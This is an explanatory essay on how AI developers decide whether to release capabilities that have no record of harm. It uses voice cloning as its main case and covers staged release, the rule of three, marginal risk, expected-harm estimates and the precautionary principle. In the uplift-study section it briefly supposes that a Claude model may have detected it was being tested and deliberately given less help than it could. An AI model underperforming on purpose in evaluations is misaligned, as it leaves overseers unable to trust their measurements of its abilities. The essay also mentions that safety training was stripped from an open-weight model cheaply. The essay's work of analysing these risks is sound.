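# Deciding whether to release an AI capability that has no record of harm

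## The release decision and the options for making it

A release decision is a developer's choice of who may use an AI system, on what terms and from when. Developers usually have the record of an earlier product to consult. When a system does something no earlier product did, they have no such record, and nobody can say how often people will misuse it. Voice cloning, in which software copies a person's voice from a short recording, was an early case, and two companies responded to it in opposite ways.

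On 23 January 2023, the London start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of its speech platform to the public, offering voice cloning from samples as short as five seconds (ElevenLabs, 2023). Fourteen months later, OpenAI had a similar tool, Voice Engine, which needed fifteen seconds of speech. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company demonstrated the tool but declined to release it widely, citing the risk of misuse. Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning by then.

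### Who decides

The company that built an AI system decides whether to release it. Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that no standards body determines what a responsible release is. The largest developers have written their own procedures. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards on a new model. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that the group's advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company's leadership may accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The extent of the committee's power is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wrote that the committee "supposedly" can halt the release of a model.

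Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports that explain its reasons for going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and a separate body of trustees must both approve when those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

These procedures are designed for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to steal one family's savings causes far less harm than that. Product managers, or the founders at a start-up, therefore probably make the release decision for many new capabilities.

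### Why a new modality is a harder case

A modality is a kind of input or output that a model handles, such as text, images, speech, video, DNA sequences or actions on a computer. The first product in a new modality comes without the evidence and experience that a company has when it upgrades its chatbot. The chatbot company has years of complaints, blocked accounts and press reports about the previous version, from which it can work out a base rate, meaning how often a harm occurs per use, per user or per year. It also has filters whose failures it has seen, and staff who know what abuse of a chatbot looks like.

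Incident counts for an AI capability start only after someone releases it. For example, the OECD's incident monitor dates its entry on *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* to 30 January 2023, one week after ElevenLabs opened its platform.

Safeguards lag too. ElevenLabs was still choosing among them after the abuse had begun. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* reported that its ideas ranged from asking users for identification to dropping the cloning tool and checking each request by hand. Filters also don't carry over easily from one modality to another. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how OpenAI, in preparing GPT-4o, which takes in and produces speech directly, had to adapt safety systems made for text and build new classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden.

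The abuse team has the same problem. OpenAI (2025) says its teams write usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violators, and pass the lessons back to researchers. All of these tasks except writing policies require live users.

A capability becomes less new in this sense as its record grows. In March 2024, OpenAI could at least study what had gone wrong for others, including robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. By September 2026, Google was selling voice cloning from 30 seconds of audio, after a check that the speaker had consented (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*).

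### The gradient of release

Developers can release a system to varying degrees. Solaiman sorted the generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release, and called the range a gradient. The most restricted level is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. Next, in order of increasing openness, come gradual or staged release; hosted access, where people use a model on the developer's servers through a web page or chat window; access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model; downloadable models; and the fully open system, for which the developer also publishes the training data and code.

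Staged release is slightly different from the other levels in the list because it is a timetable for moving through them. At several levels, the developer can also gate the system by screening who gets access. So "release" covers the separate choices of who may use the model and where it runs.

A developer's control over a model depends on where the model runs, as *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or change it. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and the developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting an account. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls.

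Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same effect by publishing only some of the files. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the full model, offensive replies included. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages, publishing successively larger versions. Shevlane similarly does not count this as structured access, because anyone with a copy could alter it.

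When a developer has no base rate of harm to work from, what it can learn at each release step and whether it can reverse that step matter most.

| Step | Who can use the system | What the developer can observe | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Whatever the staff try, and nothing about strangers | Yes, unless the system has already acted outside the company |
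| Trusted testers | Chosen partners and outside evaluators | Use by people who have agreed to rules, and attacks by people asked to attack | Yes, by ending their access |
| Capped access | A limited number or type of users, or limited uses | Real use and early misuse, on a small scale | Yes, apart from outputs that users have kept |
| Public product | Anyone with an account | All requests, but little of what people do with the results | The service, yes; the outputs, no |
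| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing | No |

A system that can act on its own can affect outsiders even when it is only used internally. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed incidents in which advanced models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Trusted testers give good evidence about a capability's benefits but rather poor evidence about its abuse. The partners who tried Voice Engine, including an education company and a hospital group, had all agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, so their behavior could not show how often strangers would do it. Outside evaluators do try to make a model misbehave, but their time is limited. The European Union's code of practice for large models sets a minimum of 20 business days for their evaluations,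 and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no leading company that appeared to have given more. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

Developers can enforce a cap because they host the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its text generator, through an API from 2020. It divided uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case, and it could watch for violations and close accounts. Anthropic's plans of October 2024, which are on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), provide for extensive supervision. They set out controls on who gets which version, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a procedure for quickly patching the model's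 defences when somebody finds a way around them.

A host can see what users request but not what they do with the results. It has a record that someone generated an audio clip, but it doesn't know whether the clip was later played to someone over the phone. Solaiman noted that harms may be invisible before deployment and hard to trace to a particular system afterward. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI treats many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, as better suited to monitoring after release than to testing before it.

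Access caps are also imperfect, because users share passwords and screens, and files spread even further. Stability AI, a British company, first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, and that nobody can take back. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that a host that publishes them can no longer monitor or slow their use, revoke access, update the safeguards or retire the model. Its tests also become less useful, because they covered the original model and not the altered versions. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. They grant that open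 weights have benefits, such as private use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing, and they would restrict only the most capable systems.

However, the openness of a release is a poor guide to how many people the capability reaches. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. Ordinary home computers cannot run the largest models, so a free web page may put a capability in front of far more people, including more ill-intentioned ones, than weights that few can run. But a developer can close a web page and cannot take back released weights, which is the case for releasing in stages and leaving the weights until last. One technical expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed such a sequence, from research papers to an API to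 the weights.

### Three defaults and open release

A default is what a developer does with a new capability unless specific evidence leads it to do otherwise. Under a precautionary hold, the developer withholds the capability because it cannot rule out serious harm, even though nobody has shown any. In a partial hold, it withholds only one function or one kind of training data and releases the rest. Under capped access, the developer releases the capability but limits the number or type of users, the purpose, the volume or the price, and intends to widen or withdraw the release later. Under a red-team-first rule, release depends on the results of tests by people or programs that deliberately try to produce harm. A company that will launch regardless of the results is not following this rule.

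This section compares the other options with open release, in which a developer makes a capability available to anyone at once, as a public product or as downloadable weights. ElevenLabs released its cloning tool as a public product and kept the model on its own platform, so it could still consider withdrawing the tool a week later.

A developer can follow more than one of these defaults, at the same time or in turn. For example, it can red-team a model before release and then cap the number of people it exposes to the capability. OpenAI treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. A model that has passed its tests may therefore still surprise its developer, and a cap limits the damage if it does. With GPT-4o, OpenAI combined red-teaming with a partial hold, under which it planned to restrict the model's speech to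 preset voices recorded by actors.

A developer can also move from a hold to a cap. By October 2026 OpenAI was letting eligible customers clone voices from recordings. Each speaker had to record a fixed statement of consent, and each organisation could make at most 20 voices.

### Holds and delays

Many systems stay unreleased for reasons unrelated to safety. They cost too much to run, they do not work well enough, or the company's lawyers worry about the training data. Such a delay ends when the problem is resolved, whereas a precautionary hold should end when there is evidence that the harm is unlikely or that a safeguard works.

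The two look alike from outside, because in both cases there is no product. A company may also have more than one motive. According to Shevlane, OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. Solaiman found that developers withhold training code and similar components because of competition, intellectual property and misuse. The company is usually the only source on its own reasons, and some observers do not believe it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions, "not safety". Anthropic's risk reports help somewhat, but they cover models that the company has deployed, and a company may publish no reasoning about a capability it never releases.

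Voice Engine shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why a company is withholding a capability. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse and mentioned that it was an election year. It said any wide release should have two safeguards, a check that the speaker has consented and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody may copy. It did not give a release date or say what test result would lead it to release the tool. In 2025, after the American election, BGR found that the tool was still limited to a small group of partners. The public evidence is consistent with the company still fearing misuse, finding the safeguards too expensive, or turning its attention to other products.

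## Estimating harm when none has been recorded

OpenAI could not have known how often the public would misuse Voice Engine, because only a few chosen partners had used it. The American economist Frank Knight wrote about this kind of ignorance in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the odds, as a fire insurer can with decades of claims on similar houses, and "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty.

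Large AI developers admit that the probability of their most serious risks is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the industry's association, contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where risk estimates often rest on how frequently components have failed. Estimates for advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that exist often come from experts' judgment.

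A developer usually knows something about the possible harm before a release. It may have run a preview in which nothing went wrong, and it may have statistics on an older kind of fraud or the opinions of specialists.

### What a clean preview shows

Suppose testers use a new capability n times and nobody comes to harm. If each use independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

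(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation when n is above 30.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns that zero recorded cases don't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends 3/n as the upper limit on the risk, where n is the number of patients.

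For a preview of 10,000 clean sessions, the limit on the rate of harmful sessions is 0.03%. At 100 million sessions a week, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful sessions a week. To lower the limit to 100 a week, the developer would need three million clean sessions.

The 30,000 is the upper bound from the preview at 95% confidence, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

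A developer that wants a best guess has to add a prior, which describes how likely it thought each possible rate was before the preview. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean sessions, it gives an average rate of 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01% here. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It gives 0.5/(n + 1), or about 0.005%. The same preview therefore leads to a guess of 10,000 or 5,000 harmful sessions a week, depending on which prior the developer chooses, and neither prior is based on facts about the product.

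Both priors imply that the developer expected half of all sessions to cause harm before the preview, which a developer is unlikely to believe. Suppose it instead expected a rate of one in a million, as firmly as if it had already observed a million sessions. The 10,000 clean sessions would then lower its estimate from 100 harmful sessions a week to 99. A small preview can therefore rule out a very dangerous product, but it barely changes the estimate of someone who already thinks harm is rare.

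### Why a preview looks safer than a release

The rule of three applies only to people who behave like the testers. A company that picks its own testers, as OpenAI did for Voice Engine, will tend to pick people who follow the rules. More sessions with the same people add little if harm depends mainly on who the user is. In that case, if 200 testers produced the 10,000 sessions, the sample size is effectively 200, and the limit becomes 1.5% of users, or 15,000 people in a public of one million.

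The rate can also rise after release as attackers learn. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for danger thresholds that all AI companies could share, cites tests in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated company network. The agents got further when they had more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A preview that allows only modest computing power would therefore miss what a patient criminal could do with more.

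The developer may not hear about every harm. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered the survey, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% have answered, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. When a developer learns of only a fraction d of the harms, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). If d is one in ten, the preview of 10,000 sessions is consistent with up to 300,000 harmful sessions a week. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, drug-safety analysts sometimes allow for under-reporting by multiplying the cases they have seen by up to ten, but this doesn't help when no cases have been seen, because the result is still zero.

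For many new capabilities, d is probably low because the harm happens away from the developer's platform. A victim of voice cloning who complains will go to a bank or the police, and the complaint may reach national figures a year or more later. The FBI, for example, published its 2024 internet crime figures in 2025. An eight-week preview will end long before then, as will the first months of a public release, when it is most tempting to treat a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety.

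The rule is least useful for harms that are very rare and very large. Suppose one session in a billion leads to $1 billion of damage. The average damage is then $1 per session, a hundred times the average if one session in 10,000 led to a $100 theft. A preview of 10,000 sessions would miss the disaster 99.999% of the time. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion sessions without a disaster. That would take 30 weeks of public use at 100 million sessions a week, and the developer should expect three disasters in that time.

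### Analogies with older technology

When a developer can learn little from its own data, it can look at what people did with earlier tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did this for two kinds of misuse of open-weight models. For fake sexual images of real people, the earlier tools were Photoshop and face-swapping programs. For finding flaws in software, they were fuzzers, which search for flaws automatically, and similar tools that attackers and defenders had used for years.

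Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be considerable for the images and low for the software flaws. Both capabilities had well-known predecessors, so that cannot explain the difference. Two years of incidents had already shown that people without Photoshop skills could now produce pictures of specific victims. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. The firmer judgement, the one about images, therefore came from a record of harm, which a new capability lacks.

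The other judgement no longer holds. It rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, a system of AI agents had found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The analogy with fuzzers was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it gave no way to predict when models would stop resembling fuzzers.

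Comparisons with industries that have excellent safety records have a different problem. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, aviation safety is mostly about preventing unintentional failures, while AI developers worry more about people who cause harm on purpose. Fraudsters, unlike metal parts, change their behaviour when engineers fix a weakness.

### Asking experts

Experts can estimate the likelihood of harm when there are no statistics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary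 of the project, reports that models had already reached some of these abilities, and that the specialists' estimates fell almost back to 0.3% if governments required screening of DNA orders and developers put safeguards on their models.

Because these forecasts are conditional, a developer can use them to learn which abilities to test for and which safeguards the specialists think are worth having. But such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check the 0.3% forecast.

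Researchers have been able to check forecasts against results in a few cases. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, did better than specialists in virology and biosecurity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI risk experts, acknowledges as limitations that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

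Specialists have made the opposite mistake about the progress of AI itself, which they have underestimated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress was much faster, and experts in machine learning had expected even less than the forecasters. A panel of specialists may therefore overestimate the harm that a given ability would cause while underestimating how soon it will arrive, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

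Panels are also expensive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of attack, but human experts have validated the estimates of AI's effect for only one. Some researchers now use language models to simulate the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls this promising because the simulated estimates correlate highly with human ones. However, the human groups disagree with one another, and nobody has calibrated their estimates against real outcomes, so close agreement with them is weak evidence that the simulated estimates are accurate.

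A developer can at least test whether its reviewers are paying attention. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three.

### Controlled uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers produce new evidence by giving one group of people an AI model and another only ordinary tools, usually internet search, then comparing how well the groups perform a task a wrongdoer would need to do. This is the only one of the substitutes that can reveal, before release, an effect nobody had predicted.

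The results so far depend on the model and the task. A 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone. Anthropic later measured how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

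A larger problem is that the result is hard to turn into an estimate of harm. An uplift of 2 means twice the baseline, and the study does not provide the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. Even with a baseline, doubling someone's skill doesn't necessarily double the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would correspond to only a twofold increase in the likelihood of an outbreak.

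The same gap would appear with a milder capability, such as voice cloning. A company could have volunteers take calls from cloned and real voices, and count how often they mistake a clone for a real voice. This would measure how convincing the clones are, but not how many criminals would use them to make calls.

### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues set out a way of organising such evidence. They wrote it for open-weight models, and asked how much these add to the harm that people could already do with closed models or older tools. Their framework has six steps, shown here with telephone fraud by voice cloning as an illustration:

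1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out, such as a small gang that rings elderly people and pretends to be a grandchild.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens already, without the new model.
3. List the existing defences, such as a bank's checks on unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
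6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Some had shown that a model could produce something dangerous but did not examine whether a search engine could too. The framework is useful for correcting that omission, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only known kinds of harm. The second limit matters more for a new modality, where the first step is largely guesswork.

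Companies quickly adopted the idea, but with a different comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under OpenAI's version, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

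There are sensible reasons to judge a release by its marginal risk. A safeguard achieves little if the same capability is available elsewhere without it, and a company that keeps to a fixed historical standard may lose ground to careless rivals. Williams and colleagues also accept that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. But the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Voice Engine would have added little risk compared with the voice cloners already on sale in March 2024, but much more compared with a world without AI voice cloning.

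*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. It warns that with the post-AI baseline, every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 63%. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of these developers, calls this "risk creep".

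The comparison with competitors also assumes that one more careless product makes no difference. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone. A company also rarely knows enough about a rival's safeguards to say they are weaker. Open-weight models add a further difficulty because people keep altering them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, and notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

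Marginal risk is a useful measure for a new capability as long as the baseline is a fixed date before the capability existed. If the baseline moves, the result mostly reflects how many other companies have already released similar capabilities.

### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues combine several of these substitutes in a single calculation. Their aim is to translate companies' differently worded thresholds for cyberattacks into one unit, dollars of expected harm per year. They start from a simple product:

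expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the loss from each success. The total estimate is the sum of the results for ten kinds of attack, from stealing passwords to crippling a country's infrastructure.

The first step is to set a baseline for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, here $500 billion a year. This estimate combines victim surveys with spending on security. For comparison, the FBI's total of reported losses for 2024 was $16.6 billion. The $500 billion is then divided among the ten kinds of attack. Password theft, for instance, is put at 80 million attempts, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which makes $80 billion.

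In the second step they add AI, using a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume the model increases the number of attempts by some proportion, then multiply the extra attempts by a success rate and a loss per success. For password theft, the added loss is 0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, it is 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten, the model adds $67.9 billion in losses a year if anyone can use it through a public API.

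The third step adjusts for the form of release. Each form gets a multiplier for its expected harm relative to a public API, which is set at 1. Open weights get a multiplier of 2 because users can remove the safeguards, which doubles the total to $135.8 billion. The total is $39.3 billion for an API with safety filters, $0.32 billion for access limited to vetted customers, and almost nothing for internal use.

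Finally, they compare the results with $1 billion, the damage at which California law treats an incident as catastrophic. To stay below that, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows (1 ÷ 67.9).

Most of the inputs are assumptions, as Anterola and colleagues say themselves.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime | $500 billion | Published estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
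| Attempts, success rates and losses before AI | Ten sets of figures | Chosen so that they add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20% | Assumed |
| AI success rate against large companies | 60% | Six successes in ten simulated attacks |
| Other AI success rates | 0.1% to 30% | Assumed |
| Multipliers for the form of release | 0 to 2 | Assumed |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | None | Assumed |

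Even the only success rate based on a test is uncertain. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and an earlier evaluation of the same model recorded three. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for the separate stages of an attack, they get 8.4%, and they don't resolve the disagreement. They also list older models that failed all ten attempts as having a success rate below 5%, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

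The test result has little effect on the total. By the paper's own figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, mainly through an assumed increase in password theft and other common fraud. The same calculation would also have counted against releasing the previous generation of models, so it cannot show that the new ability is what makes a public release dangerous.

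Other simplifications raise or lower the total. If AI helped defenders enough to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But the calculation includes only extra attempts and leaves out any help AI gives to criminals who are already active. If all password thieves succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the added harm from password theft would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The $1 billion figure is also a poor comparison, because the law applies it to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion consists of small thefts spread over a year.

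Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that the estimated harm from public access to such a model exceeds $1 billion a year. This is plausible, since their assumptions would have to overstate the harm by a factor of about 68 for the claim to be false. Their result for vetted customers is much weaker. They estimate that vetted access is about 200 times safer than a public API, but that ratio comes almost entirely from multipliers for which they have no data. They say that these multipliers are targets for an audit and that the calculation should not determine release decisions.

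The same method did not produce a number when applied to biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks have been so rare that N is effectively zero, and nobody has observed P or h. A wrong estimate for biological attacks could therefore stand indefinitely, whereas figures on breaches and losses will eventually contradict a wrong estimate for cybercrime.

A voice cloner or an image editor falls somewhere between these cases. Police and bank records give a rough idea of h, the loss from a successful fraud, and an experiment with volunteers can estimate P. The developer still has to guess how many people will try (N) and how many of them its safeguards will stop. It can measure these two numbers only by giving strangers access.

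## Arguments for waiting and arguments for learning by release

A developer that can measure a capability's harm only by giving outsiders access has to decide whether to release it without that measurement. Governments have faced the same problem with asbestos, highways and carbon emissions, and many of the arguments about AI releases come from those disputes. Kaivanto (2025) observes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that rival interest groups now advocate opposite principles for AI, one favouring precaution and the other innovation.

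Most of the texts behind these principles are about what a government should allow. A developer knows more about its product than a regulator does and profits from releasing it, so some of the arguments apply more strongly to a developer than to a government, and others less strongly.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded a suspected link with lung disease because nobody had proved it. By the time someone proved the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

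A much-quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from 1992. It concerns environmental damage, and the argument is short:

1. An activity threatens serious or irreversible damage.
2. Scientists are not certain that the damage will occur.
3. A cost-effective measure would help to prevent it.
4. Governments should therefore not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone the measure.

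The weak form of the precautionary principle says that a lack of proven harm is no excuse for doing nothing, but it leaves open how much anyone should do. A developer that applied it to a voice cloner could still release the product, but could not skip a cheap consent check because nobody had misused the product yet.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, considers the weak form trivial because everyone already follows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, since people have often used a lack of proof to argue against regulation. It also cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who replies that the weak form rules out some ways of making decisions. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, needs probabilities, so someone who has none and refuses to act without them violates the principle. This matters for AI because a company that restricts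 a product only when data on harm justify it would never restrict a new modality at launch.

The strong form of the precautionary principle is much more demanding. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, as in the statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that it also drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. A developer would have to show that a capability is safe before releasing it, which, by the rule of three, no preview of ordinary size could do.

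Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form gives no guidance at all:

1. The strong form forbids any step that creates a risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Every available step creates such a risk, including doing nothing.
3. The strong form therefore forbids every step.

The second premise is true of at least some AI releases. If a developer withholds a tool that finds flaws in software, the flaws it would have found stay open to any attacker who finds them another way.

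Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. These habits probably distort a regulator's judgement more than a company's, because a company that holds back a product knows what revenue it is giving up, while a regulator may never hear from the people a banned product would have helped.

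Defenders of the principle mostly reject Sunstein's first premise. The economist Alan Randall replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The Wingspread statement calls for examining every alternative, including no action. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the reversed burden of proof, arguing that it makes firms research the risks of their own products. This argument is stronger for AI than for most consumer goods, because before release nobody can test a model without the developer's permission. If outsiders had to prove the danger, a developer could avoid delays to its launch by not testing for danger.

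### Limiting precaution to unacceptable outcomes

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle more precise with maximin, a rule from decision theory under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would pick the first, because 6 is better than 5, even if the chance of getting the 5 is only 1%.

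The philosopher Stephen Gardiner kept the rule but restricted its use. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, applies it only where three conditions hold, which he took from John Rawls:

1. The people deciding do not know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
2. They care little about what they could gain by being less cautious.
3. The less cautious options could lead to an outcome they cannot accept.

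In a later version, Gardiner added that the bad outcome must be realistic. His test case was climate change. Some possible outcomes were catastrophic, nobody knew the probability of an abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost "only" 2% of world production.

This version survives Sunstein's objection, because most risks no longer trigger the principle. But its verdict now depends mostly on the conditions, and people who disagree about a release will also disagree about whether it meets them. Gardiner accepts this, and thinks that many critics of the principle are really arguing that its conditions do not hold in a particular case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a more basic objection, that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does. A captain who slows down in fog, for example, is being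 careful without comparing worst cases, and a capped release is closer to this than to staying in port.

Minimax regret, a rival rule, gives some weight to lost benefits. A developer following it works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Suppose a capability brings a benefit of 20 and, if it turns out to be harmful, a loss of 30. Under maximin, the developer holds it back, because the worst result of holding is 0 and the worst result of releasing is −10. Under minimax regret, the developer releases it, because holding back a harmless capability would leave the developer 20 worse off than the best choice, while releasing a harmful one would leave it only 10 worse off. With a loss of 200, the developer would hold the capability back under either rule, so the choice of rule matters for moderate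 harms but not for very large ones.

Both rules require a list of possible outcomes. *‘We simply do not know’* distinguishes Knightian uncertainty from ignorance, in which people cannot say what kinds of harm they face. A developer with a new modality is often partly ignorant in this sense. It can't compare worst cases it hasn't thought of, and if it counts every disaster it can imagine, maximin will rule out every release.

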